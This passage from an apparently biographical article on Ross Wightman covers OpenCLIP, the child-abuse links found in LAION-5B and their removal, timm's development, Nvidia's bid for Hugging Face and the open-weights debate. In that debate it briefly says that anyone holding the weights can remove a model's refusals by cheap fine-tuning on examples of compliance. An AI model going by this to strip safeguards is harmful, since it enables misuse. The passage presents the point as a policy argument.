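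A larger dataset helped only if training was long enough. After training on 13 billion examples, counting repeats, the smallest model scored slightly lower with the dataset of 2.3 billion pairs than with the one of 400 million (62.5% against 63.2%). After 34 billion examples, it scored higher with the larger dataset (66.5% against 64.1%).

The scaling laws also predicted the ImageNet-1k accuracy of models that hadn't been trained yet. The predictions were 79.1% for ViT-g/14 with 34 billion examples and 80.5% for the larger ViT-G/14. OpenCLIP contributors later trained both models and got 78.5% and 80.1%, the second with 39 billion examples. The predictions were slightly too high, but good enough to help decide whether a training run was worth its cost.

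ViT-H/14 was the best model in the study, at 78.0%, but open encoders have since surpassed it. In 2023, the DataComp project selected 1.4 billion image-text pairs from the web more carefully and got 79.2% from the much smaller ViT-L/14. In 2025, Google's SigLIP 2 reached 85.0% and Meta's Perception Encoder 85.4%. Google and Meta released the weights but not the training data, as OpenAI had done with CLIP in 2021.

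### Abuse material in LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. He used LAION's scores for explicit content to choose which links to check, then compared the images with databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. He found 3,226 suspected entries, roughly one in 1.8 million, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number may well be higher, since fingerprints match only known images and many links no longer worked.

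LAION had anticipated the danger but not dealt with it adequately. Schuhmann and colleagues had used CLIP to try to remove illegal content, and warned that harmful images were likely to pass automated filters. They tagged legal pornography, about 3% of the images, and left it in so that researchers could study it. They strongly recommended academic use only, but in the same paper they presented Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B, as evidence of the dataset's usefulness.

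LAION took LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M offline as soon as the findings became public. On 30 August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION had checked its links and images against lists from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford, and removed 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse material, including the 1,008 that Thiel's report had confirmed. These removals account for almost none of the reduction in size. The new dataset comes in two versions, "research" and "research-safe". The second also leaves out most other sexual content.

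Defenders of open data can fairly point out that Thiel found the links because the dataset was public. OpenAI collected its 400 million pairs from the internet too, but no outsider can run the same check on them. Publishing the dataset also let LAION's critics help repair it, and anyone with an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete what LAION removed.

But LAION-5B had been public for about 20 months by then. People had copied it and trained models on it, and LAION had no way to recall the copies or make their owners clean them. A list of links is also dangerous because anyone who downloads the images may acquire illegal material without knowing it. A company that finds such images in a private dataset can delete them before they spread.

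LAION didn't have to publish the links to have them checked. It could have asked the child-protection organisations to compare them with their lists before the first release, as it did before the second. This weakens the argument from discovery. Open data makes outside scrutiny possible, but datasets must be screened for material this harmful before they are released.

### OpenCLIP in 2026

OpenCLIP is still under development. Version 3.3.0 came out on 27 February 2026 and version 4.2.2 on 10 November, according to the *open-clip-torch* page on piwheels, an index of Python packages. Wightman still contributes, mostly small experiments.

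Hugging Face's *Model card for naflex_ViT-B-32.cc12m* documents one of them. Wightman compared eight models, each trained on two graphics cards with a public set of about 12 million image-caption pairs. Two were ordinary CLIP models, and the other six also learned to write captions. The captioning models were better at finding the right caption for a picture (36% to 39%, compared with about 35%), but worse at zero-shot classification on ImageNet-1k (37% to 38%, compared with 40% and 43%). Since the CLIP models came from earlier tests with another optimizer and a batch size four times as large, the comparison can't isolate the effect of captioning. The card includes this caveat and describes the published weights as a research checkpoint, "not a production model".

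One of those CLIP models uses NaFlex, which lets a vision transformer process pictures in their original proportions instead of squeezing them into a square. Wightman is now extending this to sound. On 2 June 2026, he proposed a change to OpenCLIP titled "NaFlex + audio", which SemanticDiff's *mlfoundations/open_clip* lists as open. In July, he adapted timm's NaFlex transformer to handle other arrangements of patches for a model called NaFlex-CLAP, according to *PyTorch Image Models*.

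CLAP applies CLIP's objective to recordings and their descriptions. Programs commonly turn a recording into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each pitch is at each moment. An image encoder can cut this grid into patches as it would a photograph. Longer recordings give wider grids, so an encoder that accepts images of any shape is a natural choice.

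## Hugging Face, the departure in 2026 and his case for open AI

Hugging Face, which had sponsored LAION-5B, hired Wightman in June 2022. The company was best known for the Hub and for Transformers, a software library that began with language models. Wightman planned to integrate timm more closely with the Hub.

### What changed for timm's users

On 20 February 2023, timm moved from Wightman's own GitHub account to Hugging Face's. Wightman reported that the library had gained almost 300 pretrained models since he joined the company, an increase of more than 40%, and had nearly 1,000 in total. Close to 500 of them were on the Hub by then.

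Users noticed the new model names first. Since version 0.9, every model in timm has accepted a full name such as resnet50.a1_in1k. A bare "resnet50" still works, but it loads whichever weights timm lists first, so giving the full name makes results easier to repeat. Wightman also rearranged the code, which broke some older programs until their developers changed a line or two. He had offered test versions for months beforehand, but he wrote in *PyTorch Image Models* that "not everyone transitioned".

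On the Hub, each set of weights has its own page with a model card, which typically lists who trained it, on which data and at what image size. Before these pages existed, users often had to piece this information together from a paper and comments in the code.

In January 2025, timm models became usable in Transformers. Until then, teams using Transformers for text and timm for images generally needed separate code for each. A wrapper called TimmWrapperModel now puts a timm network in the form that Transformers requires. The botanist could therefore fine-tune a ResNet-50 with the same training tool she uses for a language model. This is more convenient for her but doesn't improve accuracy, because the network does the same arithmetic as before.

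Hugging Face, whose platform had developed around text, gained a large, carefully checked collection of image models and a popular project. A copy of the project page with release notes up to July 2025 shows 35,139 stars for *PyTorch Image Models*, more than two and a half times as many as in September 2021.

Wightman spent part of his last months at the company working on optimizers. Most people use Adam or its variant AdamW, and researchers often claim to have found something better. In November 2024 he was sceptical of one such claim, about an optimizer called ADOPT, but he tried it during routine tests and found it beat Adam "every time (so far)".

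In October 2025 he added Muon, which treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the strength of each update across directions. His version uses AdamW for weights that this doesn't suit. Two months later he added a variant, AdaMuon, which he thought more competitive with AdamW on image tasks. He retrained a few small vision transformers with an optimizer closely related to AdaMuon and reported "a small boost".

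### Maintaining timm from outside

Wightman released timm 1.0.26 on 23 March 2026 and called it the "first maintenance release since my departure from Hugging Face". He gave no reason for leaving in the release notes. He hadn't mentioned a departure in his previous release, on 23 February, so he probably left in the four weeks between. He writes in his X profile that he is now building AI systems "or investing in startups that do it better", but he doesn't name the startups.

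He continued to work on timm, publishing six releases between 23 March and 3 November 2026, when version 1.0.31 came out. The previous six took about five months, so the pace dropped a little, but the notes for autumn 2026 list far more changes than those of the year before. Volunteers also contribute a good deal. For example, Yonghye Kwon helped add the image encoders of Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4.

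Many of the changes are repairs. Besides the bugs that AI agents found in August, Wightman fixed one in October in a family of vision transformers called GCViT. The code mixed information from different images in the same batch, so the result for one image could depend on the others. Testing one image at a time can't reveal this bug. He doesn't mention whether an agent found it too.

In September, he also added support to timm's training scripts for pictures with several correct labels, such as a photograph of a beagle and a tabby. The scripts use binary cross-entropy, as the ResNet study did.

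Wightman also added a learning-rate schedule in October that reduces the computation needed to find out how long to train. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and most schedules lower it gradually towards the end of a run of fixed length. Comparing 100, 200 and 300 epochs therefore takes three complete runs, or 600 epochs in all. The new schedule keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. A researcher can train once for 270 epochs, save the network after 90, 180 and 270, and finish the three copies separately with 10, 20 and 30 epochs of falling learning rate, for a total of 330 epochs.

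### New packages

PyPI lists 16 packages under Wightman's name. The most ambitious of the new ones is timme, which he calls "timm, evolved". He published the first version on 27 April 2026 and two more by 8 May, according to PyPI (2026).

In timm, the encoder and the classifier share a single block of code. A program that needs only the encoder has to remove the classifier, and one that needs the intermediate grids has often had to use a separate wrapper. timme splits every model into an encoder and a replaceable "head", and sorts timm's existing weights into the two parts. The results are bit-for-bit identical to timm's, according to the *timme* project description on PyPI.

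timme can also train encoders on unlabelled images. To test such an encoder, it compares the vector for a new picture with the vectors for labelled ones and takes the class of the nearest. This measures the encoder directly, with no classifier to train.

The package covers about 120 models from nine families, and about 80 families are still missing. Wightman calls it a proof of concept and warns against using it in production, but he plans to turn it into a full replacement for timm. It still depends on timm for its layers and downloads.

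Wightman has published two PyTorch ports of Gemma 4, Google's family of open-weight models that accept text, images and sound. The packages, gemma4-pytorch-codex and gemma4-pt-claude, are evidently named after the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic. He says in *gemma4-pytorch-codex* that he made it with Codex running GPT-5.4.

Like his early ports, this one needs to be compared with the original. His tests do this for text and images, but for sound he lists only the weaker check of prompting the model to transcribe a recording. He tested one small model far more than the larger ones, and he warns that pictures full of text are still difficult. An agent can save weeks of typing on such a port, but users still depend on how thoroughly someone has checked it.

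Two more packages, tty-agent and bbs-gym, let language models operate programs through a text terminal. In *Spree*, Wightman (2026) describes a related test environment built around a bulletin board system, a kind of dial-up service people used before the web. The models log in like human users, play the system's games and write on its message boards. The system runs in a container, and all the connections he lists are local to the computer.

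Wightman returns to images with pixr, which connects an image encoder to a text decoder so that a model can read a document without a separate character-recognition step. A companion package, chugr, prepares PDF files and image-text pairs for training.

### Nvidia's offer for Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the company that controls timm's GitHub account, its documentation website and the Hub, which hosts its weights. Wightman would then be maintaining his library in an account controlled by a company he has never worked for, although it once gave him hardware.

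Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the platform would remain open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it. He said it had more than 18 million users and 3 million models.

Critics doubt that Hugging Face can stay neutral under Nvidia's ownership. The Register, a technology news site, compared the deal to a carmaker buying both the main fuel distributor and the main training system for mechanics, according to Huxiu's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026). A year earlier, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

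The sale had not closed by 4 December 2026. Huang had lost his post on 12 November and returned to it on 1 December, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the plan was still on. The companies still expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

timm's code is fairly safe whatever happens. Its licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone copy, change and republish it, and GitHub users had already made about 5,000 copies by 2025. If a new owner shut Wightman out of the repository, he could continue in one of his own. The weights would be more trouble. Someone would have to store them elsewhere and change the download addresses for a very large number of models.

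A gradual tilt towards Nvidia's products seems more likely than a closure. Huxiu says Nvidia might favour its own products when it allocates computing time or writes documentation. But timm leaned towards Nvidia long before the deal. In January 2026, Wightman published new speed measurements for all its models, which he had taken on three Nvidia graphics cards.

### Should open AI be restricted?

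On 30 October 2023, Wightman wrote on X, "Open source AI must not be shut down in the name of safety." President Biden signed an executive order on AI that day, and Britain's AI safety summit began two days later. Wightman's reasons were that open AI counterbalances the growing dominance of companies that offer their models only as closed services, and that losing openness and transparency would be "a much bigger threat to long term AI safety".

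His library supports the point about dominance. A company that sells access to a model can raise the price, alter the model or withdraw it, and its customers have to accept this. Nobody can do that with the library's 2021 ResNet-50 weights, because anyone may keep a copy. However, open models are a counterweight only while someone keeps releasing good ones, and either Google or Meta, which now produce some of the strongest open image encoders, could stop releasing them.

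How transparent a model is depends on which parts are open. Outsiders can use the weights to test a model and study its inner workings, but the weights show little about the training data. David Thiel could find links to abuse material in LAION-5B because the dataset itself was public. But timm includes networks that Google and Facebook trained on private data, which Wightman can't see either. It can also be unclear how people are allowed to use open weights. ImageNet was meant for non-commercial research only, and Wightman recommends legal advice to anyone who wants to use weights trained on it in a commercial product. His argument is therefore stronger for projects like OpenCLIP, whose data and code are public, than for models released only as weights.

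The most serious objection is that nobody can take released weights back. Suppose a language model can write malicious software, and its developer has trained it to refuse. A developer that runs the model as a service can watch for suspicious requests, block accounts and fix a weakness for all users at once. It loses these options when it publishes the weights.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can also remove the refusals, which come from the weights, by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. This takes little compute compared with the original training, as it does for the botanist. A developer considering a release should therefore ask what the model can do without its safeguards. If the answer is wrong, the developer can't recall the copies, as LAION discovered with its dataset.

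Supporters of open weights reply that the danger of a release should be measured only by the harm it adds. A criminal may already have other open models, or may bypass a closed one's safeguards. Delangue goes further and argues that closed models can't provide an effective defence. He says defenders will far outnumber attackers if everyone has access to the weights. Huang cites Linux, the open-source operating system, as a precedent.

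This is plausible for software. A hospital can have an open model check its software for flaws without sending confidential code to another company, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. But many people install fixes late, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. The argument fails for dangers with no quick remedy. If a model could help someone produce a new pathogen, millions of well-meaning users with the same model would not have a vaccine ready in time. The point about existing alternatives also weakens as models improve, because the first open model with a dangerous ability gives criminals something they could not get elsewhere without a provider watching.

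Wightman's post is a few sentences long, and he doesn't estimate either of the risks he compares. It is a convincing objection to a general ban, because shutting down open AI would take useful tools away from researchers and small companies, and most of those tools pose little danger. But it doesn't follow that every model should be released, and he proposes no test for deciding which ones to hold back.

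His own record only partly supports his case for open AI, because most of the models he has published are image encoders. People can misuse image encoders, for instance to track someone across surveillance cameras, but they can't use them to write an attack program or learn how to make a poison. The argument today is mostly about language models such as Qwen3.8-27B, which became the most-liked model on the Hub in September 2026, according to EconoTimes. Wightman's Gemma 4 packages bring his work closer to such models, though Google had already released the weights.

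The case for open weights has powerful backers in 2026, including Huang, who co-wrote an open letter arguing that open weights widen access to AI and spread leadership in it across companies, institutions and communities. He also has a commercial interest, since he says open models now drive half of Nvidia's business. That interest doesn't make the letter wrong, but it complicates the argument Wightman made in 2023. Wightman wanted open AI to limit the dominance of a few companies, and Nvidia, which is now buying the main platform for open models, has been under antitrust investigation for years.
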